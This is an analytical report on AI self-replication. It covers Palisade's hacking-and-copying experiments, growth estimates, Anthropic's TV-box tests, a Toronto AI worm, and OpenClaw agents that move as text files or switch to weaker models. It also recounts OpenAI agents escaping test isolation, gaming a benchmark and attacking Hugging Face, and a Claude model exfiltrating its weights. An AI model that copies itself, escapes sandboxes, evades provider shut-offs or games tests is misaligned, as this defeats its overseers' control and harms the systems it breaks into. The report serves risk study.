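Palisade measured later steps separately with Qwen3.5-122B, starting each from a saved copy that an earlier agent had set up. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The targets also differed, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that copies get worse. At the third step the model refused 327 of 421 times, although its weights were the same as before, which shows that a chain can stop because a copy refuses to continue.

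### Where the figure of 13,000 copies comes from

Palisade also built a public simulator of how agents would spread if copying themselves were as easy in the real world as it was in the test. The simulator uses the experiment's success rates and times, lets every copy make further copies and assumes that targets never run out. Opus made 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulation, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

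A simple formula for growth gives about the same number. If every copy keeps trying, each attempt takes a time *T*, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, then the expected number of copies after a time *t* is

(1 + *p*)^(*t*/*T*).

Palisade says each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. At 45 minutes each, twelve hours allows 16 rounds of attempts. With Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, this would result in 1.81¹⁶, or about 13,000, copies. With a success rate of 33%, it would result in fewer than 100.

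The larger number, 13,000, is also based on every copy being another Opus, but the copies in the experiment were Qwen3.5-122B. If Opus made the first copies and each of those succeeded 19% of the time, as Qwen did on its first step, there would be about 65 copies after the same 16 rounds. To reach 13,000, an agent would have to copy a model as capable as Opus 4.6, and so far the experiment has only shown agents copying weaker models.

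The Decoder reports that Palisade calls the figure an upper limit. The test machines had weak defences, and the agents knew which ones to attack. A real outbreak would also run short of suitable machines, and defenders would remove copies as it spread. The simulator is useful for showing how sensitive the result is to the success rate, since small improvements compound with every round.

### Being able to copy and wanting to

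The researchers told the models to replicate. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science he worried more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks than about a powerful model roaming the internet.

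Palisade agrees that it tested whether models can copy themselves, not whether they would choose to. Its paper considers both a person releasing a self-copying agent on purpose and an AI system acting on its own. In the first case, the model's inclination doesn't matter because the person supplies the goal. In the second, the system would need a reason to copy itself, and it might also have to steal its own weights, which GPT and Claude didn't have to do in the test.

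There is some evidence that models are inclined to copy themselves, but mostly from situations that researchers designed to provoke it. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. In another experiment they cite, more than half of the models tried to replicate when their work came under pressure. But AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as scores on the component tasks rose.

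Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not have a lasting motive to replicate. They expect this to change as developers train agents for longer tasks, since an agent that keeps running and has more resources can finish more of its work. The prediction is plausible, but the experiment gives no evidence for it.

Refusals show some inclination against self-copying, but they offer little protection. Qwen often objected that the task involved unauthorised access, but whether it refused depended partly on how the researchers described the task. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train the refusals away, so for these models, whether an attempt would work matters more than whether the model tends to refuse.

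Company policies now put less weight on replication. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved this ability to a research category that doesn't delay a model's release. Giving replication less weight is harder to defend now that models are no longer failing at it.

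### Soft targets

Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, told The Guardian that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". According to Futurism, he accepted that this was probably the first time a model had exploited a security flaw to copy itself to a new server. But he thought the results might look much less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring, and noted that malware has been copying itself for decades.

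Palisade concedes most of this. In its paper, it lists protections that the targets lacked, including intrusion detection, and says that real websites rarely store login details where the agents found them. It responds that the flaws were simple examples of types common in real software, and that other researchers are already showing rapid progress in hacking. It considers the copying that follows a break-in to be its main contribution.

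That defence is reasonable, but it means the 81% figure has little meaning outside the laboratory. If an agent breaks into one in a hundred real machines it tries, and then sets up a copy four times out of five, fewer than one attempt in a hundred leads to a copy. Agents can try many machines, so they might still spread, depending on how many attempts they can make before somebody notices.

### Moving 119 gigabytes unnoticed

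O'Reilly expected people to notice the files. He compared sending 100 GB through a company's network after every break-in to walking through a china shop while swinging a ball and chain. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 GB, far more than a conventional worm.

Air and colleagues reply that large model files are normal traffic in places that work with AI, and that the agents moved them in several ways, which makes it harder to write a rule that catches every transfer. They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes each copy took with the ten days that companies typically take to detect an intrusion. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the ten-day figure covers all kinds of intrusions, most of which involve nothing as conspicuous as a 119 GB transfer.

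Still, the traffic may look least suspicious where a copy is most likely to go, because machines that can run the model often belong to people who regularly download such models. An office network would rarely have a reason to carry a file this large, but few offices would have a computer that could run the model.

In some successful runs, the agent worked out that Qwen was publicly available and downloaded it to the target from Hugging Face instead of sending the weights from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did it most often. A limit on outgoing data would not stop such a copy, although it could still protect weights that exist only on a developer's servers.

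### Finding a machine that can run the copy

Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that have suitable graphics processors, are reachable over the internet and have flaws that the agent can exploit. Only a small share of internet-connected servers have such processors, and the experiment didn't test whether agents could find those that do. The simulator's 13,000 copies would need thousands of these machines within half a day.

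An agent with money could rent a machine instead. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two high-end processors that together cost $5–8 an hour. The smaller Qwen models ran on a single processor for $1–2 an hour, so one copy of Qwen3.6-27B would cost roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. But the agent would have to earn the money and get past any identity checks, and the company renting out the machine could switch it off.

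The hardware requirement is also falling. Qwen3.6-27B is less than a quarter of the size of Qwen3.5-122B and succeeded more often, and Palisade notes that models of its size can run on consumer graphics cards. Watkins is probably right that a model as large as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can't currently spread this way. The models most likely to spread are the smallest ones that can still copy themselves, and Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggest that these may soon need only cheap household devices.

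## Running a model on cheap household devices

An Android TV box is a small computer that connects to a television and streams video. Off-brand boxes cost about $55 and often have weak security. Anthropic has warned that small open-weight models may be months away from spreading across such devices on their own. The warning is based on experiments by Zhou and Freeman, who work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

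If small AI models can copy themselves onto household devices, oversight becomes harder. The largest models, some with perhaps 5 trillion parameters, have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Nobody has that kind of control over models running on millions of TV boxes.

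Zhou and Freeman's TV boxes had 4 GB of memory each, less than most new phones. Until recently, such hardware seemed too weak to run a language model. *Import AI 432* (Clark, October 2025) described a prototype of malware that used a language model on the infected computer itself. Its developer thought the technique would work only on "high-end workstations" and a new class of PCs with AI chips.

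### Three separate experiments

To replicate across household devices, a model has to find a device, gain the right to run programs on it, move the weights and harness there, start inference, and repeat these steps from the new device. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* takes this list from Anthropic's report. Anthropic ran three experiments, each with a different model, and none covered the whole process on real household devices.

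The TV-box experiment tested whether cheap devices can run a fairly capable model at all. The researchers split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 boxes. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second.

The set-up experiment tested whether a small model can get inference running on many kinds of hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model with 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, these included Macs, small Nvidia boards and a gaming PC, but also data-centre chips from Google and AMD. The result is therefore stronger evidence of versatility than of an ability to run on cheap devices.

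The spreading experiment used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers started an agent on one and told it to find the others, copy files to them and start a model on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the process without GLM-5.2's help. The smaller models could ask a larger one for advice, but Tom's Hardware reports that they couldn't make meaningful use of it.

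| Experiment | Who or what did the work | Model that ran on the devices | Devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV boxes | The researchers | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 15 real TV boxes | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | Not the point of the test | Nine hardware types | Inference running on eight |
| Spreading | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight simulated Android devices | All eight in four of five trials |

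### Why no small model has copied itself this way

In the spreading experiment, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, on the simulated devices. It did not copy itself because it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for those devices. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread, because Llama wasn't directing any of it.

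GLM-5.2 couldn't simply have moved onto TV boxes either. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 372 GB. If Anthropic also stored Gemma's weights at 4 bits, each of the 15 boxes held about 0.87 GB, and GLM-5.2 would need about 430 boxes at that rate.

The researchers also left access to the eight devices open, so the agent didn't need a password or a security flaw to get in. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), Zhou and Freeman therefore call their result an upper bound on real-world success. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system project Rocky Linux, said the experiment was "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the agents with instructions to spread. He added that, even so, it did not demonstrate the claim in the headline.

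Kurtzer is right that the experiment doesn't demonstrate a small model replicating. His point about instructions matters less, because Anthropic, like Palisade, was testing ability, not inclination. Open access is unrealistic for a well-made device, but fairly realistic for the ones Anthropic is worried about. Centrum.cz reports that some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with the same kind of access open, and that the Kimwolf botnet exploited it. Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes.

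According to Zhou and Freeman, the smallest model that can reliably complete the whole process (the floor) is still larger than the largest model the devices can run (the ceiling). The floor depends on the task. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, a model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in a third of the runs it accepted, but onto machines with powerful graphics processors. Small models can therefore sometimes replicate on such machines, but it is not yet known whether they can do so on weaker hardware.

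Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that running a model on cheap televisions isn't a major threat in itself. That is a fair judgement of the TV-box experiment alone, which shows where a replicating model could run if somebody had one.

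### Saving memory costs speed

The number of devices a model needs is

devices = memory the model needs ÷ memory each device can spare.

At 4 bits per parameter, Gemma's weights take up 13 GB. Four boxes with 4 GB of memory each could hold them if all that memory were free, but the operating system and the model's working memory need space too. Tom's Hardware considers 4 GB a luxury for boxes of this kind. If each box had only half a gigabyte free, the weights alone would need 26 boxes.

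A model can be split across several boxes because its weights form layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, each box held two layers. The first box runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on through all 15. The model then has its next token, and the process starts again. Adding boxes therefore adds memory but doesn't speed up the generation of a single text, because 14 of the 15 boxes are idle at any moment.

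At 0.39 tokens per second, each token takes about 2.6 seconds. A step of 1,000 tokens, such as a short plan followed by a few commands, takes

1,000 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2,564 seconds, or about 43 minutes.

The boxes would produce around 34,000 tokens in a day. Each copy in the Bun port wrote about 11 tokens per second, so the boxes would need 28 hours to write what one of those copies wrote in an hour. They would also need time to read files and error messages.

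Gemma was already a good choice for slow hardware because it uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token (the "A4B" in its name refers to these active parameters). It still needs the memory of a 26-billion-parameter model, but a model of the same size that used all its parameters would have to do more than six times as much calculation per token.

Outside the laboratory, the boxes would probably be slower and less reliable. Anthropic's boxes shared a local network, but few homes have 15 TV boxes, so a real group would have to communicate over the internet. If each of the 15 transfers took an extra tenth of a second, generating a token would take about four seconds. The group also stops working if any one box does. If each box is switched on and connected 95% of the time, all 15 are available only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). Storing each layer on several boxes would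 make the group more reliable but require more boxes.

### Why the number of copies would double in days

Anthropic estimated how long a model would take to set up inference on a new device, based on the speed of the boxes and the number of tokens models used in its set-up tests. Tom's Hardware reports estimates of 28–51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours for Gemma. At 0.39 tokens per second, Gemma's times correspond to about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, the same work would take 17 to 35 minutes.

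The growth formula for Palisade's simulated outbreak, with *T* as the time per attempt and *p* as the success rate, also gives the doubling time:

doubling time = *T* × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *p*).

When every attempt succeeds, the doubling time is *T*, which is three to six days for Gemma. Qwen3.5-9B is faster but fails more often. In Anthropic's tests, it succeeded at set-up 45% of the time at first, which would mean a doubling time of roughly two to four days. When it left notes for later copies, their success rate rose to between 61% and 84%. At 84%, the doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.4 days. These figures exclude the time needed to find devices, get into them and move the weights.

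Tom's Hardware points out that a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes. It also calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 years of agents' work, even at 28 hours each. But the agents would share this work, and their number would grow after every round. Starting from one Gemma instance, 17 doublings would produce about 131,000 in 50 to 106 days if every attempt worked and nobody removed any copies. Real growth would be slower, partly because defenders would have weeks to respond.

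Such a fleet's limited computing power is a better reason for scepticism. Anthropic estimates that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could run 133,000 instances of Gemma, one for every 15 devices. Their combined output would equal that of about 40 H100s, Nvidia processors made for data centres. Palisade's pairs of high-end processors cost $5–8 an hour, so someone could rent comparable capacity for perhaps $100–160 an hour. The fleet's advantage is that it doesn't depend on an account that a rental company could cancel.

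The fleet would also be bad at tasks that need long thought. An instance that takes 43 minutes on one step can't respond quickly to a defender, and running 133,000 of them doesn't shorten that step. The fleet would be better suited to jobs that split into many small pieces, such as trying to get into a large number of devices.

The estimate of days applies to a model that works out each installation for itself. A hybrid could spread much faster. Tom's Hardware describes one in which ordinary code handles the routine work and a model runs only when something unexpected happens. Once a model had worked out how to set up one type of TV box, a script could repeat the procedure on thousands of identical ones.

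Tom's Hardware expects network traffic to reveal such a system. The traffic across a whole fleet would be enormous, but 0.87 GB per box is less than an hour of high-definition video, which these devices are built to stream. Uploading that much from a home would be more unusual than downloading it, but Zhou and Freeman note that copies could download their weights from a public site, as some of Palisade's agents did.

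### A worm that runs its own model

A worm can avoid much of the speed problem by using cheap devices for access and running its model on stronger machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes one built this way at the University of Toronto and partner institutions. The harness spreads to any machine the worm can control, but the model runs only on those with a graphics processor. Copies of the harness on weaker devices send their requests to one of these machines. When the worm takes over another machine with a suitable processor, it starts another copy of the model there, so it doesn't depend on a central server.

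Earlier worms came with a fixed list of security flaws to exploit. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, could not spread to machines whose owners had installed the right update. The Toronto worm examines each machine, works out how to attack it and tries something else if that fails, so fixing one flaw blocks only one of its routes. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended, and exploited them.

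The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and household-type devices. On average it gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and copied itself to 20.4, or 62%. Some of those copies included only the harness, while the model ran elsewhere. The copies made further copies, reaching an average of five generations and a maximum of seven.

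Like Palisade, Guan and colleagues made their test easier than the real world by planting common security flaws on the machines. They made it harder in another way by giving the worm no means of hiding and not asking it to cover its tracks. The paper was still under peer review when they released it, and they withheld details of the harness. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* reports that the model is freely available, but the researchers haven't named it. Outsiders therefore can't yet repeat the experiment or tell how much of the result depends on the harness.

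The harness probably matters a lot. Guan and colleagues argue that small models already make good enough decisions but lack some of the facts they need, such as the exact form a command must take. Their harness supplies those facts when the model needs them. If they are right, tests with simple harnesses underestimate what small models can do.

The Toronto worm comes closer to self-sufficiency than anything in Anthropic's report, because the model that directs the spread also runs on the captured machines. It doesn't show that TV boxes would be enough, because the model needs a single graphics processor, which could be a gaming card or a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, 80 GB can hold a model several times larger than the 30-billion-parameter model that Anthropic treats as small.

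A company that sells access to a model can refuse a request or close an account. The main consequence for oversight is that no AI company can do this to the worm, because the worm's model runs on stolen machines.

### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. They measured general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

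A model could reach that score and still fail to replicate, because the index measures general ability and not whether a model can complete a long series of steps without a fatal mistake. Replication requires this, and small models now have trouble with it. Small models could also succeed sooner than the forecast suggests. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to pass, so the minimum ability needed may be well below its level, and the Toronto worm suggests that a better harness can make up for some of the difference.

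Even if the forecast is accurate, the model would still have to get into real devices, and on TV boxes it would need most of an hour for 1,000 tokens. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Reuters that the scenario is a possibility to study, not a firm prediction, and that its probability is unknown. That caution seems right, because the forecast is an extrapolation from a general index to one specific task.

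Zhou and Freeman describe a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices as one form replication could take, as quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. They also mention a powerful model that breaks into data centres quickly and a model that obtains computing time through scams, so they don't assume that replication will start on TV boxes.

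As of November 2026, no published test appears to have confirmed or refuted the forecast. The closest evidence is METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to thezvi, it found the same rough doubling of pace in the company's scores on the Epoch index. If small open-weight models are also improving faster, a forecast based on their historical rate could be too cautious. But METR studied Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and thezvi says the case for acceleration is weaker for public models alone. A direct test would repeat the spreading experiment with a newer model of up to 30 billion parameters and have it install itself.

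## Agents that consist of a few text files

An OpenClaw agent can spread without moving any model weights, whereas spreading in the experiments so far meant getting weights onto at least some of the new machines. OpenClaw is a free harness that the Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025. According to TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained*, it runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and reaches a model such as Claude over the internet. A handful of text files, about 50 KB in all, distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another.

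### How an OpenClaw agent runs

The *Agent workspace* page of OpenClaw's documentation lists an agent's files. One holds the agent's operating instructions, and another, called SOUL.md, describes its character, tone and limits. Others hold its name, the user's preferences and the agent's long-term memory, and there is a log for each day. The files are ordinary text, which both the user and the agent can edit.

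When a user asks the agent to rearrange a meeting, for example, the harness combines standard instructions, a list of available skills, the text files and the conversation so far into one prompt. It then sends the prompt to the company that runs the model. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* points out that the model has no information about the agent's history except what the harness includes in this prompt.

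The model outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as the calendar. For a request, the harness runs the tool on the user's computer, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer, which the harness delivers and saves. By default, a single run can last up to 48 hours, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*.

The agent can also start work without a message. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how the harness wakes the agent on a schedule, normally every 30 minutes, to check whether anything needs attention.

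The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent has to write down whatever it learns, and the model reads these notes at the start of each new session.

### What has to move and what can stay

OpenClaw recommends backing up the folder of text files. Its instructions for moving an agent to a new computer are to copy the folder, point the harness to it, and check that the harness has found it.

| Part of the agent | Does it have to move? |
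|---|---|
| Instructions, character and memory | Yes, about 50 KB |
| Records of past conversations | Optional |
| Passwords, account keys and settings | The copy needs these or new ones; OpenClaw keeps them outside the folder |
| Harness | No, anyone can download it |
| Model weights | No, they stay with the provider |

In early 2026, a writer on AI safety called agents that spread this way "personality self-replicators". The writer argued that weights are hard to steal because they are very large and some companies have begun to guard them. An agent that leaves the weights where they are only has to upload a few files, install a public program and start it, all of which current models can do. It also needs a server, but some hosting companies offer small ones for free. To pay for more, it might use a payment card its owner had given it, or earn money through odd jobs or scams. The writer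 expected this kind of replication to appear sooner than replication with weights because it requires a much less capable model.

The author also expected evolution to make the problem worse, because copies can edit their own files, and versions that survive and spread better will become more common. Computer viruses change too, but unlike them, an agent could plan improvements to its next version. Still, many lineages die out, and an edit that makes an agent better at its work won't necessarily help it spread.

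The argument is weakest on how an agent would get started on a new machine. Sceptical readers replied that agents have trouble with the tests websites use to keep out bots, and that an OpenClaw agent running on a leading model tends to ask permission before doing anything. Every model failed the identity check in AISI's evaluations, which partly supports the first objection. But an agent doesn't need to pass such a check if its owner has given it a cloud account. It can create a second server with the owner's password, and the owner may not notice until the bill arrives.

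### Fifty kilobytes against 119 gigabytes

The largest model that agents copied in Palisade's experiment takes up about 119 GB, or 2.4 million times as much as 50 KB. On a connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, sending 119 GB takes more than 26 hours, while sending 50 KB takes 0.04 seconds.

The copy also has to download the harness, which contained about 4.7 million words in early 2026, or very roughly 30 MB of text. That is thousands of times smaller than the weights, and the download looks like any other installation of a popular program. O'Reilly objected to Palisade's result on the grounds that somebody would notice the files. That objection doesn't apply here, because a company can set an alarm for outgoing transfers of 100 GB but not for every transfer the size of a short document.

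A running copy is inconspicuous to a hosting company, because it needs no graphics processor and looks like any other small program that sends requests to an AI provider. The provider can see much more, because the harness sends the model the text files containing the agent's instructions and character along with the task.

At about 4.5 characters per token, 50 KB of English text is around 11,000 tokens. An agent that does nothing except check in every 30 minutes sends its files 48 times a day, or about 530,000 tokens. A thousand idle copies would send about 530 million tokens a day. AI providers together process tens of trillions of tokens a day, so that volume wouldn't stand out. The provider might notice the repeated text, though, because a thousand accounts would be sending nearly the same 11,000 tokens. Copies that rewrote their files would be harder to match, and providers would also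 have to avoid cutting off people who had merely started from the same template.

### The same agent on a different model

An OpenClaw user can change the model behind an agent with one setting, and the harness can also make the change automatically. According to OpenClaw's *Model failover*, when a provider is overloaded, a key stops working or the credit runs out, the harness tries the user's other accounts with the same provider, then moves on to the next model on a list the user has set up. The replacement answers only that message, and the next message starts with the original model again. Hermes, a similar agent, can switch to another company's model in the middle of a session, according to Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*.

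Whether it is still the same agent depends on how one defines the agent. Its name, memories and unfinished tasks carry over, so there is a good case for calling it the same agent on Chalmers's view, which ties identity to a thread of memory. Anyone who identifies an AI system with its weights would say that a different system is now using the first one's files.

Agents have written about this on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post. *Humans Welcome to Observe* reports that some compared switching models to body dysmorphia. Another text from the site reads, "I am only who I have written myself to be." These posts are weak evidence of what it is like to be such an agent, if it is like anything, because models learn from human writing about identity and humans may have prompted or written some of the posts.

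Changing models matters for oversight because most of the habits that safety training creates, including refusing harmful requests, are in the weights. An agent that moves to a model with weaker safety training keeps its goal and notes but may stop refusing such requests. OpenClaw's automatic switching is mainly for technical failures, and it normally doesn't switch models after a refusal. If an OpenAI model refuses a request on cybersecurity grounds, OpenClaw can try one other OpenAI model, but it doesn't send the request to another company's model. However, OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can change that rule.

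### What the provider can cut off

An agent whose model runs elsewhere needs an account, a way to pay and a provider willing to serve it. If it loses any of these, its files remain on disk but it can't do anything. A text-file agent therefore usually has a central shut-off point, which a model spreading with its own weights would lack.

Providers have already used this power, though for commercial reasons. Early in 2026, Anthropic began suspending accounts that used Claude through OpenClaw. On 4 April, it stopped subscribers from running OpenClaw on their flat-rate plans and moved them to pay-as-you-go prices, which raised some users' costs by up to 50 times, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Google customers complained of being cut off too, in a forum thread titled *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using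 OpenClaw Agent*. One, who paid $250 a month, could still chat with Gemini in a browser but could no longer connect programs to it.

These cases show that providers can recognise this kind of use and stop it for many customers at once. The measure is imprecise, since it also affected people with harmless assistants. It also wasn't completely effective. Soon after Anthropic's block, developers were sharing a way to make an agent's requests look like ordinary use of the company's own software.

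Price also limits how many copies can run. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, the idle agent in the calculation above costs about $1.60 a day, and a thousand of them cost $1,600 a day. Agents that do real work cost far more, and *Humans Welcome to Observe* mentions a user who spent $300 in two days on what he thought were basic tasks. Somebody has to pay for each additional text-file agent, whereas copies of a conventional worm run for free on its victims' machines.

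### Getting around the provider

Open-weight models weaken the provider's control because many companies can offer the same model. If one company closes an agent's account, the agent can use its files with another. Intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, make switching easier. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* shows how to reach a model through OpenRouter. The company running the model still receives the text, but its customer is the intermediary, so it may need the intermediary's help to find out whose agent sent the text.

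According to the argument, the first wave of such agents was unlikely to do much harm, partly because open-weight models were then too weak at long tasks. Only a few companies had good enough models, and each could refuse to serve the agents. This reason is weaker now that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 has passed Zhou and Freeman's spreading test.

An agent could also avoid providers by using an open-weight model on a machine it controls, which OpenClaw supports. But somebody would have to put the model's large weights on that machine, so the agent would lose most of the advantage of being small. A compromise would be to have one powerful machine run the model for many lightweight copies, much as the Toronto worm did, but defenders could then stop all those copies by finding that machine.

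An agent using a stolen account key looks to the provider like a paying customer, at least until the key's owner sees the bill. Such theft is a realistic concern around OpenClaw. Mondaq's *What Is OpenClaw, And Why Should You Care?* (2026) reports that researchers found security flaws in a quarter of the downloadable extensions, and that some extensions were built to steal login details. When someone resells access, the provider sees the reseller's account and can close it, but this also cuts off the reseller's other customers. In both cases the provider can still act, but it takes longer to work out what is happening, and a copy that has several keys can switch to another.

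### What such agents have done so far

As of November 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of an OpenClaw-type agent copying itself from machine to machine outside human control. At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still treated self-replicating AI as a future threat, though a less novel one than it seems.

People copy these agents routinely. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a tool that starts new agents on rented servers with a single command. The lab also says that its agents install tools they need, fix bugs they run into and write down what they learn. The agents therefore keep themselves running to a modest degree, on servers that the researchers provide.

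The closest thing to spreading happened on Moltbook in its first days. An agent founded a religion called Crustafarianism, and other agents could become "prophets" by running a script that changed their own configuration files. By the next morning there were 64 prophets. Mondaq calls the script a self-replicating payload that happened to be harmless. It created no new agents, so this was closer to a chain letter than to reproduction. But if an agent's character is a text file, changing the file changes the agent. Spreading by conversion would avoid the hardest steps in the argument for personality self-replication, because the converted agent already has a computer and a paid account.

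It is unclear how much of this the agents did on their own. TechTarget reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that some viral Moltbook posts came from bots whose owners were promoting their own products. He thought the site's content was probably a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics humans had chosen.

A controlled test by Anthropic gives firmer evidence about a related behaviour. The company assigned three instances of the same Claude model to move a shared program to a different programming language, but gave them conflicting objectives. The instances attacked each other with self-replicating malware, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Anthropic designed the test to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real use. The agents spread malware rather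 than copies of themselves, but the result shows that an agent may use self-copying programs to help with an ordinary task.

Other projects are mostly promises. Moltbunker claims to offer a network where agents can rent space and copy themselves without any company in charge. If it worked, no hosting company could switch a copy off. The argument's author thought it was probably a cryptocurrency scam, and a reader who looked into it found no working demonstration. The developer of another project, Automaton, wants to create self-replicating agents and deliberately release them. Such agents would still have to pay for their computing, which has been difficult. An agent called Kudzu ran up computing costs and failed to earn any money, according to ClawBeat's *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (2026), a summary of a report by 404 Media.

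## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: speed and communication among agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI made their own message board during a security test that OpenAI had set up to keep them apart. Over five days they left more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them used it to organise an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Their advantages were speed and communication. They did not copy themselves anywhere, and OpenAI had started the instances involved.

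Two reports from 26 August 2026 describe the incident. One is OpenAI's account of its own investigation. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details. METR took no payment, and says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions.

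### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

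The benchmark's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the tasks, the intended flaw doesn't let anyone in, which nobody had planned. Agents given such a task, some with enough computing budget to run for several days, looked for other ways to get a passing score.

The isolation failed because the agents all depended on a shared internal service. They could leave messages for each other through it, and they used flaws in it to reach the internet.

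Agents had started using the service this way two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. By 26 May, some had used information from the notes to get online, and a team at OpenAI had seen some of this activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

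| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI staff traced an alert to the test and its message board, but let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service | OpenAI took it offline, erased the messages and resumed testing with a fresh installation |
| 8–10 July | Started a new board, got online and found Hugging Face login details that users had exposed | OpenAI did not notice |
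| 11–13 July | Ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code collections | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to its agents, and it stopped the test |
| 21–25 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role and shut the research model down |

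When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it didn't know that its own agents were the attackers. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

### What the message board added

Within three hours of the first message on the new board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent suggested how to calculate the flag for any task from published information. Another, which had extracted its own flag, confirmed that the method worked. Without the board, every agent would have had to discover the method for itself.

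As far as METR could tell, the agents could then have submitted their flags and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded from it that a scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI hadn't installed any such check. The mistake spread through the board as efficiently as the discovery had, and hundreds of agents spent the following days trying to fool the supposed check.

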